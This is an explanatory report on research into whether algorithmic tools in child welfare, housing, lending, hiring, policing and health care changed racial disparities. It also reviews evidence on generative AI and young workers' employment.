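| Updated files | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

In the original files, investigations of both groups rose by about 10 points when the tool arrived, but the updated files show no noticeable rise. Both sets of files cover the same county decisions and differ only in the rules for counting them. Someone working from the original files could have blamed the tool for drawing many extra families into the system.

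The comparison with the score alone held up much better in the updated files. The hypothetical gap was 17.9 points, down from 20 in the original files. Both sides of the score-alone comparison cover the same children in the same period, so a mistake in the files tends to affect both. In a before-and-after comparison, an error that is more common in one period can look like an effect of the tool.

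### Did the tool narrow the gap?

*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) is an early evaluation that the county commissioned from two Stanford researchers. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if it led to further action, and a decision to turn a report away as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. According to Cheng and colleagues, the evaluation found that the tool reduced the racial gap in screen-in rates but may have increased the gap in accuracy. *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), on the blog Child Welfare Monitor, emphasizes that the evaluation found no "large or consistent" racial differences in outcomes. The researchers had only 17 months of follow-up, too little to detect moderate effects reliably.

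*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) covers 79,725 neglect reports from January 2010 to September 2019. Before the tool arrived, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child. After it arrived, the gap narrowed by 3.3 points, or 31%. Among reports with the same score and similar details, the gap started at 6.4 points and narrowed by 3.1.

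The gap narrowed most for reports with scores of 18 to 20, where it fell by 6.0 points from 9.2. This suggests that much of the narrowing came from the default to investigate, which could be overridden only with a supervisor's approval. In the Colorado trial, where the score came with no such default, Grimon and Mills found that the racial gap narrowed among low-scoring children instead.

Rittenhouse and colleagues have to assume that the gap would have stayed the same without the tool. That might not hold because a 2014 state law broadened the definition of child abuse and required more people to report it, which could have changed the mix of families in the data. The researchers adjust for the type of allegation and the type of person who reported it, and the gap shows no consistent trend before August 2016.

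The county has to investigate abuse reports whatever their score, so they can serve as a comparison for what happens after screening, though not for screening itself. Among neglect reports, the racial gap in removals from home within three months fell by an estimated 1.7 percentage points relative to abuse reports, or about half of its earlier level. The gap among abuse reports hardly changed, which is some evidence against the whole agency becoming more equal for other reasons. However, the 1.7-point estimate is only marginally significant, and the county had deleted its abuse reports from before 2015, which left about a year and a half of data from before the tool.

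It's also unclear how long the effect on screening lasted. In the yearly figures, the overall gap dropped sharply in 2016 and then rebounded, except among the highest-scoring reports, where it stayed down. In the updated files that Stapleton and colleagues used, the gap narrowed by just 0.7 points. Those files count children instead of reports and start in 2015 instead of 2010, and either choice might explain the different result. Two of the 2026 study's three authors built the tool and still work with the county, as they disclose. That is a reason to want a replication, though their study is more carefully designed than the earlier ones.

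The gap can shrink without fewer Black families facing an investigation. Among reports in the mandatory range, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screen-in rates rose for both groups, slightly more for white children. Rittenhouse and colleagues likewise think that the tool mainly added high-risk white families to the investigations. This is an improvement only if investigations help children. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that it is one, because staff less often turned away reports about children who entered foster care within six months, a rate that fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. But critics also distrust the foster care system, so a measure based on its decisions is unlikely to persuade them.

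Critics complain mainly about the records. WITF's *computer program aimed at predicting child abuse debated* (2021) quotes an article in which the political scientist Virginia Eubanks points out that the county knows a great deal about people who use public programs and nothing about parents who pay for private drug treatment or counseling. Two parents with the same problem can therefore get different scores if one has more money. An American Civil Liberties Union analysis, summarized in the database entry *Incident 502*, found that Black families were screened in at higher rates under the tool and that households with disabled residents got higher scores.

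These criticisms are compatible with the finding that the gap narrowed. A score can be more unequal than the decisions staff made before they had it and still make their decisions slightly more equal, because staff follow it in some cases and overrule it in others. A substantial gap remained. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that among children with the same risk of later entering foster care, Black children were roughly 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to face an investigation before the tool and 6 to 7 points more likely afterwards.

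### Housing: a score that replaced another score

The same county also changed how it ranks homeless people for supportive housing. Federal funding rules require some kind of assessment tool, so the county was already using one before the change. Until August 2020, staff used the VI-SPDAT, a widely adopted 45-minute survey with questions about drug use and mental health. They then switched to the Allegheny Housing Assessment, which uses county records to calculate a score from 1 to 10. The new tool predicts whether, within a year, a person will go to jail, need a hospital stay for behavioral health, or make at least four emergency room visits. The two health measures count only care paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes.

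*Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one that studied child welfare workers) analyzed 6,542 assessments of single adults from 2018 to early 2022. Under the old survey, Black and white people with the same score were equally likely to get a place in a housing program. But the survey gave white people higher scores on average, 8.4 against 7.5 on a 16-point scale, so 17.6% of them got a place, compared with 14.5% of Black people. An auditor who checked only whether staff treated equal scores equally would have missed this gap.

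The new score removed that difference. Black people averaged 7.1 and white people 6.6, and staff's decisions followed the new scores much more closely than before. But the gap in places widened from 3.1 points to 3.8, as the rates rose to 23.3% for white people and 19.5% for Black people.

Part of the reason is a backup survey, made from some of the old interview questions, which staff use when the county has too few records on someone. The person's rank then depends on the higher score. White people were about twice as likely to take this survey (24.5% compared with 11.8%), largely because the county had less data on them. Among people assessed this way, 30.0% of white people and 15.4% of Black people got a place. The published rates imply that the gap among everyone else was only 1 or 2 percentage points.

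Missing records can therefore help the same group in different ways. Eubanks worried that the child welfare tool would rate people outside the public system as safer than they were. In housing, where a high score is an advantage, people who lacked records got a second chance to score high.

The backup survey may explain only part of the racial gap. White people were also more likely to be chronically homeless or disabled, which affects eligibility for some programs, while Black people were more likely to be veterans. Once Cheng, Drayton and colleagues account for such differences, the gap among people who took the backup survey is no longer statistically significant. But the estimate shrinks only a little, and just 399 people took the survey.

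The study found no evidence that the overall disparity fell, but it could easily have missed a real change. A rough calculation from the published rates gives a margin of error of about 4 points on the change in the disparity, so the disparity could have disappeared or more than doubled.

The timing makes the baseline even less certain. The tool arrived five months after the state's stay-at-home order, when the county was changing its programs to get more people into housing quickly. Among people seeking help, the share who were chronically homeless also rose, from 25% to 35% for Black people and from 30% to 39% for white people. Every client faced the pandemic and the new score at once, and the study has no comparison county, so it can't separate the effects of the score from those of the pandemic. The county also probably wouldn't have kept the old survey indefinitely, because the survey's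 makers announced in December 2020 that they would phase it out.

### Which gaps disappear when lending is automated?

Automation seems to have removed a racial gap in small-business lending that came from how people handled applications. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) studied the Paycheck Protection Program, through which the US government backed emergency loans to small firms during the pandemic. Lenders faced no credit risk but could choose which firms to serve. Black-owned firms got their loans disproportionately from automated online lenders, especially in places with more racial animus. When conventional banks automated their processing, their lending to Black-owned firms increased.

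Not all of that increase reflects earlier prejudice, because automation also made small loans cheaper to process and let banks serve firms farther away. Both changes would help Black-owned firms even if no loan officer had been biased. The program was also unusual in that the government covered the losses. Lenders therefore had little reason to look at credit history, so an automated system had less inequality in its inputs to pass on.

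*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2022) compared mortgage lenders' decisions with the recommendations of automated underwriting systems, which do not use the applicant's race. Black and Hispanic applicants had lower credit scores on average and borrowed more relative to their resources, and the systems were less likely to recommend them for approval. Measurable differences like these explained most of the racial gap in denials. Only about 1 to 2 percentage points remained, and at least some of that reflected risk factors that the lenders could see and the researchers could not.

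Suppose a bank's loan officers deny 18% of Black applicants and 9% of white applicants, and a fully automated system would deny 16% and 9%. Switching to the system would remove 2 percentage points of the 9-point gap. The other 7 points would remain because they come from the credit scores, debts and savings that both the officers and the system consider. Those inputs may reflect earlier discrimination, but replacing the loan officers doesn't change them.

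The mortgage study also can't show how unequal lending would be if nobody used automated underwriting, since its lenders already had the systems' recommendations. Loan officers may have discriminated less because they had to justify departing from a recommendation.

Another weakness of denial rates is that they cover only people who apply. Suppose 100 Black households apply to a bank and its officers deny 20. The bank then puts an automated application online, which attracts people who had expected a loan officer to turn them away. Now 150 apply and the system denies 40. The denial rate has risen from 20% to 27%, although 110 households get a loan instead of 80. A researcher with only the denial rates could conclude that automation had harmed Black borrowers.

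## Can a tool do harm by copying past decisions accurately?

If an automated system denied exactly the applicants that a bank's loan officers would have denied, comparing the bank before and after it adopted the system would show no effect. The bank could fairly say that the system only codifies existing practice, but that defense applies only to one bank at the moment of adoption. It may fail if other banks buy the same system, if the system's decisions affect the data its next version learns from, or if conditions change and the system doesn't. It also fails if the system accurately predicts the wrong thing.

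### When every lender uses the same score

Coordination means that decision-makers who used to differ start to follow the same score. Suppose five lenders each reject 40% of applicants independently. The chance that all five reject the same person is 0.4<sup>5</sup>, or about 1%. If all five adopt one score with one cutoff, that chance rises to 40%. An audit of any one lender would find no change, because each still rejects 40% of applicants. But out of every 1,000 applicants, 400 now cannot borrow from any of the five, compared with about 10 before.

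The harm from a shared score depends on how much lenders disagreed before they used it. Real lenders were never independent, because they read the same credit reports. Suppose 20% of applicants have a record that every lender turns down, and each lender independently rejects a quarter of the rest. Each lender still rejects 40% of applicants overall, but about 20% of applicants were already rejected by every lender, so the shared score raises that share by 20 points instead of the 39 it would add if all decisions were independent.

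*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this pattern outcome homogenization and suggests that it will increase whenever different systems share components. When many decision-makers rely on the same system, researchers call this an algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) says this happens partly because few organizations can afford to build their own system.

The best evidence on real decisions comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a vendor that screened about 4.2 million applications for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database, then uses it to decide whether to recommend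 each applicant. On average, the model turns down 42% of applications, and a human is unlikely to look at those.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and among those who applied to ten, 4% got none. If the decisions were independent and every position rejected applicants at the average rate, those figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. These predictions are rough because some positions reject more people than others, but Bommasani and colleagues account for each position's own rejection rate and still find a clear excess.

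It's less clear how much of the excess comes from sharing a vendor. Separate recruiters might also have agreed about the weakest candidates, and the researchers had no measure of applicants' quality. They compare their results with an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what we would expect if the companies had decided independently. But Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing, which removes the main reason for employers to agree. A better baseline would be the same 156 employers before they hired pymetrics.

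The vendor didn't shut anyone out completely, either. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, a person would have to apply to about 25 positions of the kind that similar applicants try for, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. People in the data applied to 1.24 positions on average.

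Hiring also differs from lending because employers have vacancies to fill. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that when firms hire one after another from a shared ranking, each takes the highest-ranked candidate left, so someone rejected by one firm may still be hired by another. If 100 people compete for 60 jobs, 40 will go without under any ranking. The paper therefore argues that, without empirical evidence, there is no reason to expect much lower unemployment if firms used different systems. Lenders have no fixed number of loans to make, so the calculation with five lenders fits credit better than jobs. A shared ranking could still harm particular job seekers by leaving the same people without work every time.

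Economic models of shared algorithms show both benefits and harms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) finds that employers who share an algorithm generally choose applicants they value less, but more applicants get their first choice. Sharing an algorithm also reduces the advantage of people who can send out many applications. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that two firms can each have good reason to adopt a more accurate algorithm and yet make worse decisions on average once both use it. One possible explanation is that the second firm no longer judges applicants independently, so it can't catch the first firm's mistakes. Firms may also adapt, and *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) examines how they choose whom to interview when interviewing the same top scorers as their rivals would waste effort.

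Hynsjö and Perdoni interpret the HOLC maps as having coordinated lenders in this way, but they have no records of lenders changing their decisions to match one another.

### Feedback in predictive policing

Feedback occurs when a tool's output affects the data collected for its next version. Police discover some crimes only where they patrol, so sending them to a neighborhood because of a forecast can add to the crime records used for the next forecast.

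In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated this for drug crime in Oakland, California, using an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor of crime forecasts. They estimated drug use without police data by combining a synthetic population resembling Oakland's with a national health survey. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than the areas outside them.

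Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each part of the city. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. Up to this point the simulation shows only codification, because the forecasts matched the places where police had already been finding drugs.

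To add feedback, they assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and included those extra crimes in the data for later forecasts. The algorithm's forecasts pointed more and more strongly to the places it had already flagged.

The 20% is an assumption, and PredPol didn't forecast drug crime. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), explains that the study used drug crime because health surveys offered an independent check. It adds that the loop would make crime data unrepresentative even if they had started out representative. That is a reasonable reply about the mechanism, but the simulation still has no counterfactual, and Lum and Isaac acknowledge that human analysts often used the same records to allocate patrols.

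*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn of colored balls. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in neighborhood A and black balls for those recorded in B. Each day, the department draws a ball, puts it back and sends its one officer to the matching neighborhood. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of that color, which makes a return visit more likely the next day.

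Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B has 52% of the crime, so it should get 52% of the visits. But if B has a share p of the balls, its expected share of new balls is

0.11p / (0.11p + 0.10(1 − p)),

which is always larger than p unless one neighborhood has all the balls. B's share therefore tends to keep rising, and in the long run B gets every visit.

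Residents' reports weaken the feedback loop because they come from both neighborhoods, regardless of where the officer is sent. The table applies the formula from Ensign and colleagues to three pairs of neighborhoods. The last column gives reports and discoveries equal weight.

| Pair of neighborhoods | Busier one's share of crime | Its patrols, discoveries only | Its patrols, with reports |
|---|---|---|---|
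| Crime on 11% and 10% of visits | 52% | 100% | 54% |
| Oakland's two with the most recorded drug crime | 57% | 100% | 60% |
| Oakland's top one and a random one | 61% | 100% | 66% |

The runaway result therefore depends heavily on what goes into the data, and it can take a very long time to appear. If A and B each start with 100 recorded crimes and the department keeps every record, B would reach three-quarters of the visits only after more than 20 million further crimes. Software that discards old records, as PredPol's does, drifts faster. When Ensign and colleagues removed 1% of the balls each day in simulations of Oakland that used only crimes discovered by police, one area's share of visits approached 100% within 1,000 days.

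One proposed repair is to discard more of the crimes police discover in the places they patrol most. If police spend 90% of their time in one neighborhood and 10% in another, the department would discard from its forecasting data 90% of the crimes they discover in the first and 10% of those in the second. In simulations, this brought patrols back close to the true shares of crime. The repair assumes that an officer is equally good at finding crime in both places, and the figures for reports in the table assume that residents everywhere are equally willing to call the police. If either assumption is wrong, the repaired forecasts will also be wrong.

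Older policing methods can also create feedback. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore using PredPol's method and using hot spots policing, which sends officers to places with high recorded crime. Both methods produced feedback. The predictive method was fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it could be worse in the long run. In some versions of the simulation, the extra patrols went to white neighborhoods. Showing that forecasts create feedback is therefore not enough to show that the software made policing more unequal than it would have been otherwise.

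### What the Los Angeles trial could detect

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet on a side, to patrol in their spare time on duty. A lottery decided whether the boxes came from the algorithm or a police analyst, and officers didn't know which. The trial therefore compares the algorithm with existing practice, which the simulation of Oakland couldn't do.

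The table combines the counts from all three divisions. In one division, the algorithm had fewer days than the analyst, so the researchers scaled up its arrest count to match.

| Arrests | Black | Latino | White | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole divisions, analyst's maps | 2,245 | 2,470 | 755 | 5,470 |
| Whole divisions, algorithm's maps | 2,164 | 2,447 | 714 | 5,325 |
| Inside the boxes, analyst's maps | 82 | 67 | 20 | 169 |
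| Inside the boxes, algorithm's maps | 182 | 112 | 32 | 326 |

Across the divisions, 41% of the people arrested were Black under either kind of map. Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests, and total arrests didn't rise. This is good evidence against a large immediate effect on a division's arrests. But only 3 to 6% of arrests were inside the boxes, so even a considerable change there would barely change the totals.

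Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, and the Black share of those arrests rose from 49% to 56%. That rise is not statistically significant, but with so few arrests the margin of error on the difference is about 9 points either way, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of more than 15 points.

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the doubling in arrests to the algorithm's better forecasts, because the boxes it chose also contained about twice as many recorded crimes. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third. Dividing arrests by recorded crimes is sensible if victims reported the crimes, but it is risky for offenses that police find themselves. If an officer's presence adds both a recorded crime and an arrest, the ratio can stay the same while policing becomes heavier.

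The trial couldn't test the feedback loop that Lum and Isaac describe. The algorithm used only burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which police mostly learn about from victims, so arrests for other offenses never entered its data. Each division also alternated between the two kinds of map, so if one day's patrols changed the crime records, those records could affect later maps of both kinds. Each division took part for only 167 to 239 days.

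The trial also left out stops and searches that didn't lead to an arrest. An algorithm that matched the analysts' maps would pass the test even if those maps were already biased. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that the trial gives no guidance on whether arrests are systemically biased. They also disclose in the published article that two of them co-founded PredPol and served as directors.

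*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) examined what happens inside the boxes that PredPol draws on its maps, in an unnamed US jurisdiction of over a million people. In November 2019, the jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used, which changed the boxes. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers saw with similar boxes that they didn't.

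Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, compared with an average of 9, while calls about gunshots rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes. PredPol used both kinds of record in its forecasts. If patrols prevent a burglary, the next forecast for that block goes down, but if they lead to another report of gunshots, it goes up. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on which crimes the forecast uses. In this jurisdiction, the feedback probably mostly lowered the forecasts, which would send patrols elsewhere.

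However, arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell in the boxes and the blocks around them, with no matching fall for Black people. This widened the racial disparity in arrests even without a runaway feedback loop. Jabri had no data on where officers went, so this is the effect of putting a box on the map, not of a measured amount of patrolling.

The locations a tool flags for patrol are, on their own, weaker evidence of harm. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) found that in Haverhill, Massachusetts, PredPol directed patrols to neighborhoods with three times the city's average Latino population. This finding shows a disparity in the forecasts but doesn't measure the effect of using them.

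### Old patterns after conditions change

A tool can also do harm by continuing to apply an old pattern after the conditions behind it have changed. Suppose a bank's officers reject 30% of applicants from a certain neighborhood, and the bank trains a model on their decisions. Over the next ten years, local incomes rise and officers at similar banks lower their rejection rate to 20%, but the model still rejects 30%. Comparing the bank's rejection rates before and after it adopted the model would show no change, even though the model now rejects 10 more applicants in every hundred than officers would.

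Retraining helps only if the new data include decisions that the model didn't make. Suppose the model rejects 30% of cases, while the current standard would reject 20%. If staff follow the model in 80% of cases and apply the current standard in the rest, the next version learns a rejection rate of 28%. After three rounds of retraining, the rate is still about 25%. If staff always follow the model, retraining doesn't change the rate.

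The urn model gives a similar result when neighborhoods have equal crime rates. If A starts with 600 recorded crimes and B with 400, perhaps because police used to patrol A more, A's long-run share of patrols will nearly always end up between 57% and 63%. If they start with 6 and 4, A's average share is still 60%, but chance affects the result much more. On average, feedback in this case neither enlarges nor corrects the original imbalance.

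Some features of hiring tools could make past outcomes persist. Pymetrics uses current employees as its examples of success, so its models learn from whatever hiring practices produced that workforce, although the company tries to remove bias from each model. It also reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a bad result carries over to every pymetrics application the person makes in that time, whereas a bad interview used to affect one employer's decision.

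These features show that persistence is possible, but there is little direct evidence of the harm. The HOLC maps may have lowered house values until about 1980, but not necessarily because anyone was still consulting them. An early loss of credit could have kept a neighborhood poor long after people had forgotten its grade. Kentucky's judges drifted back to their old bail habits within a few years of the reform, so a fixed tool isn't necessarily slower to change than the practice it replaces.

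### A score that predicted cost instead of need

Developers have to choose a model's target, which is the outcome it learns to predict. An accurate model can do harm if its target is a poor substitute for what the decision is supposed to depend on.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial score that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The score predicts how much a patient's care will cost. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration, and the hospital referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctor for a decision.

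The researchers compared scores with health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, about 26% more than the 3.8 among white patients, so patients with the same score differed in need. Because Black patients have less access to care, health systems spend less on them than on white patients who are equally ill. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore give Black patients lower scores than their health warrants.

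Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that removing this disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients among those who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Only 12% of the patients in the study were Black, so an auditor who compared the program's patients with the whole patient population would have found Black patients overrepresented in the program, and might have approved the score.

The change in Black patients' share of the places from 17.7% to 46.5% compares the score with a better tool. It doesn't measure the effect of adopting the score, because the study has no data on how the hospital chose patients before. Adopting the score could have raised or lowered that share and still left it far below what the better tool would give.

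Later research has used the case mainly to work out how to build better scores. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* also deals with finding patients with high needs, and examines how the choice of risk factors affects the result when the target is flawed. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a way to spot a flawed target by comparing possible targets, such as total costs and the number of active chronic conditions. The method needs only about 1,000 patient records, and a developer could use it before any hospital bought the score.

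### How to test for each kind of harm

If a shared tool leads firms to reject the same people, records linking each person's applications across firms should show it. Employers and lenders adopt such a tool at different times, so researchers could count how many people are rejected by every firm as more firms join. They would also need to check that each firm's own rejection rate stayed about the same. If the number of people rejected everywhere didn't rise, the firms probably already agreed on whom to reject, and the tool only recorded their agreement.

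To test for a feedback loop, a police department could choose the locations of one patrol in ten at random. What officers found on those patrols would give a picture of crime that the forecasts hadn't influenced. The forecasts would be harmless in this respect if they stayed close to that picture, but moving away from it year after year would be evidence of a loop. Officers might still search harder in some neighborhoods than in others, so the department would also need another source of data, such as a survey of victims.

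A bank worried that its score was preserving past lending practice could have loan officers decide a random sample of applications each year without seeing the score. If the officers became more lenient toward a neighborhood and the score didn't, the growing difference would measure how much of the earlier strictness the score was keeping. Officers who had spent years learning from the score might reproduce it, so the bank would need to choose others.

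A poor choice of target is easier to find, since it takes only an independent measure of need, such as the diagnoses and laboratory results in a patient's record. Finding one doesn't establish whether adopting the score did harm, but the hospital's old referral lists might, because they would show who got extra help when doctors chose without a score and how ill those patients were.

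## What if nearly everyone adopts a tool at once?

Most of the methods described need a comparison group that went without the tool, such as the cities HOLC never mapped or the defendants whose judge didn't get a score. With general-purpose AI, hardly anybody has gone without, and no American city can serve as a comparison the way Raleigh did. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, in November 2022, and Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) note in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* that workers took up such chatbots faster than any earlier technology.

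Researchers have mostly used exposure designs, which compare groups that a tool could affect a lot with groups it could affect less. An accountant and a roofer got access to ChatGPT on the same day, but it can do far more of the accountant's work. This is a difference-in-differences without an unexposed group, so it measures only how much more the tool affected accountants than roofers.

Exposed jobs are mostly office jobs, which differ from roofing in many ways besides AI, so pre-trends are as much of a worry in this design as they were at the map lines. Exposure also measures what a tool could do in a job, not how widely it is used. Both problems are central to a dispute over whether generative AI has reduced the hiring of young workers.

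### The payroll evidence

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many US employers. They sorted occupations into fifths by how easily a language model was rated able to automate their tasks, then compared more and less exposed workers within the same firm. This comparison excludes cuts that shrink every kind of job in a firm by the same percentage, such as when borrowing becomes expensive. On this measure, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% in relative terms, while employment of experienced workers held steady.

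An update with data to June 2026, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), emphasizes a simpler measure. It covers firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021, with 3.5 to 5 million employees. Since November 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would be at 110% of their starting level instead of 89%, so the shortfall is

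1 − 0.89/1.10 = 19%.

Firms hired fewer young people into these jobs but did not let more of them go. The losses were also concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, and young workers' employment did not show the same decline where people mostly use it to help with their own work. This division of occupations is based on records of how people use the chatbot Claude.

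The 19% isn't an estimate of jobs lost, because some of the growth in less exposed jobs may come from young people who would otherwise have taken exposed ones, in which case the calculation counts each of them twice. The exposed occupations had 57% of this age group's employment in November 2022, and the group's total employment has fallen by only 2%. If AI moved young workers from exposed to less exposed jobs without changing the total, both kinds would have shrunk by 2% without AI. The exposed occupations would then be at 98% of their starting level instead of 89%, a shortfall of 9%, or about half the headline figure.

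The result also depends on which workers are compared. The table gives several estimates by Brynjolfsson and colleagues for workers aged 22 to 25.

| Comparison, November 2022 to June 2026 | Relative change in employment |
|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths against the other three | −19% |
| Most exposed fifth against the least exposed | −18 points |
| The same, adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation | −9 points |
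| Within firms, most exposed fifth | −5% to −7% |
| Within firms, second most exposed fifth | −11% to −12% |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and in a second sample of firms the remaining gap is too small to distinguish from zero. It's hard to know whether to prefer the adjusted figure. Perhaps the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared for work, so the adjustment removes a cause other than AI. But if AI is best at exactly what colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect.

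The within-firm estimate, which was the headline in 2025, has become weaker. The first version of the study put the fall for the most exposed fifth at about 11%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing ones. Under the original rules for choosing firms, the estimate is now about 5%, which chance could easily produce. Meanwhile, the simple gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. The headline figures, 16% and then 19%, are different measures, so comparing them hides the drop in the within-firm estimate.

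### A decline that started before ChatGPT

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, which sells AI, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that the decline began too early for AI to be the main cause. They examined 238 million online job postings. Postings for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release, just as the Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest rate rises in forty years. Almost half of the fall that the 2025 payroll study found for young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, and OpenAI did not release a version of ChatGPT for businesses until that August.

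A general slowdown in hiring might seem to hit only the young. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of every age from 22 to 65, and for a year nobody joins it and nobody loses a job. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks from 400 to 300, or by 25%, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The group aged 35 to 40 stays the same size, because 100 people turn 41 and leave it while another 100 turn 35 and enter.

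A general hiring freeze would barely change the number of experienced workers at first, which weakens an important argument for blaming AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat these workers as a kind of placebo test, because a general shock to office work ought to have hurt them too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that a similar gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21. In those groups, exposed and less exposed jobs are more alike in how much they depend on new hires, so aging should matter less.

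Unemployment insurance records show the same early timing. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) reports that the risk of claiming benefits in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022 and leveled off after ChatGPT launched. In a simple model, exposure seemed to raise that risk a lot after the launch. The apparent effect disappeared when the researchers allowed interest rates to affect exposed occupations differently from others.

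These records miss most people looking for their first job, who usually can't claim unemployment benefits. To study this group, Frank and colleagues used about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and those gaps also opened before ChatGPT was released.

It's less clear that interest rates are to blame. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity barely changes the 18-point gap. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected software and finance. They also concede that the decline within firms becomes significant only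 in 2024, and that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier fall.

Tucker (2026), in the US Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, finds that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 in the industries most exposed to AI fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, and that hiring dropped immediately. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment to monetary policy. The drop in hiring coincided with the release, but few employers could have reorganized junior work around a chatbot that fast. They may have held back on hiring because of what they expected AI to do, but something else that happened at about the same time could also explain an immediate drop.

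Pandemic over-hiring is another possible explanation for the fall in young workers' employment. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, their employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth. By November 2022 it had lost that gain, and by June 2026 it had fallen another 17 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if this were only the end of a boom, the fall should have stopped at the old level. That is a good reason to doubt that over-hiring explains the whole fall.

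But the fall was no faster after ChatGPT's launch than before. It averaged roughly 0.45 points a month from mid-2020 to November 2022 and 0.4 points a month since then, so extending the earlier trend would have predicted all of the later fall. Roth and colleagues describe a rule that allows departures from parallel trends to be as large after an event as they were before it. Under that rule, the range of possible effects would include zero.

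### Employers that adopted AI and employers that did not

Researchers can avoid much of this problem if they know which employers used the tool. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 exposed occupations such as accounting and software development, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared adopters with non-adopters before and after chatbots arrived, and could rule out average effects of more than 2% on earnings or hours. Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't.

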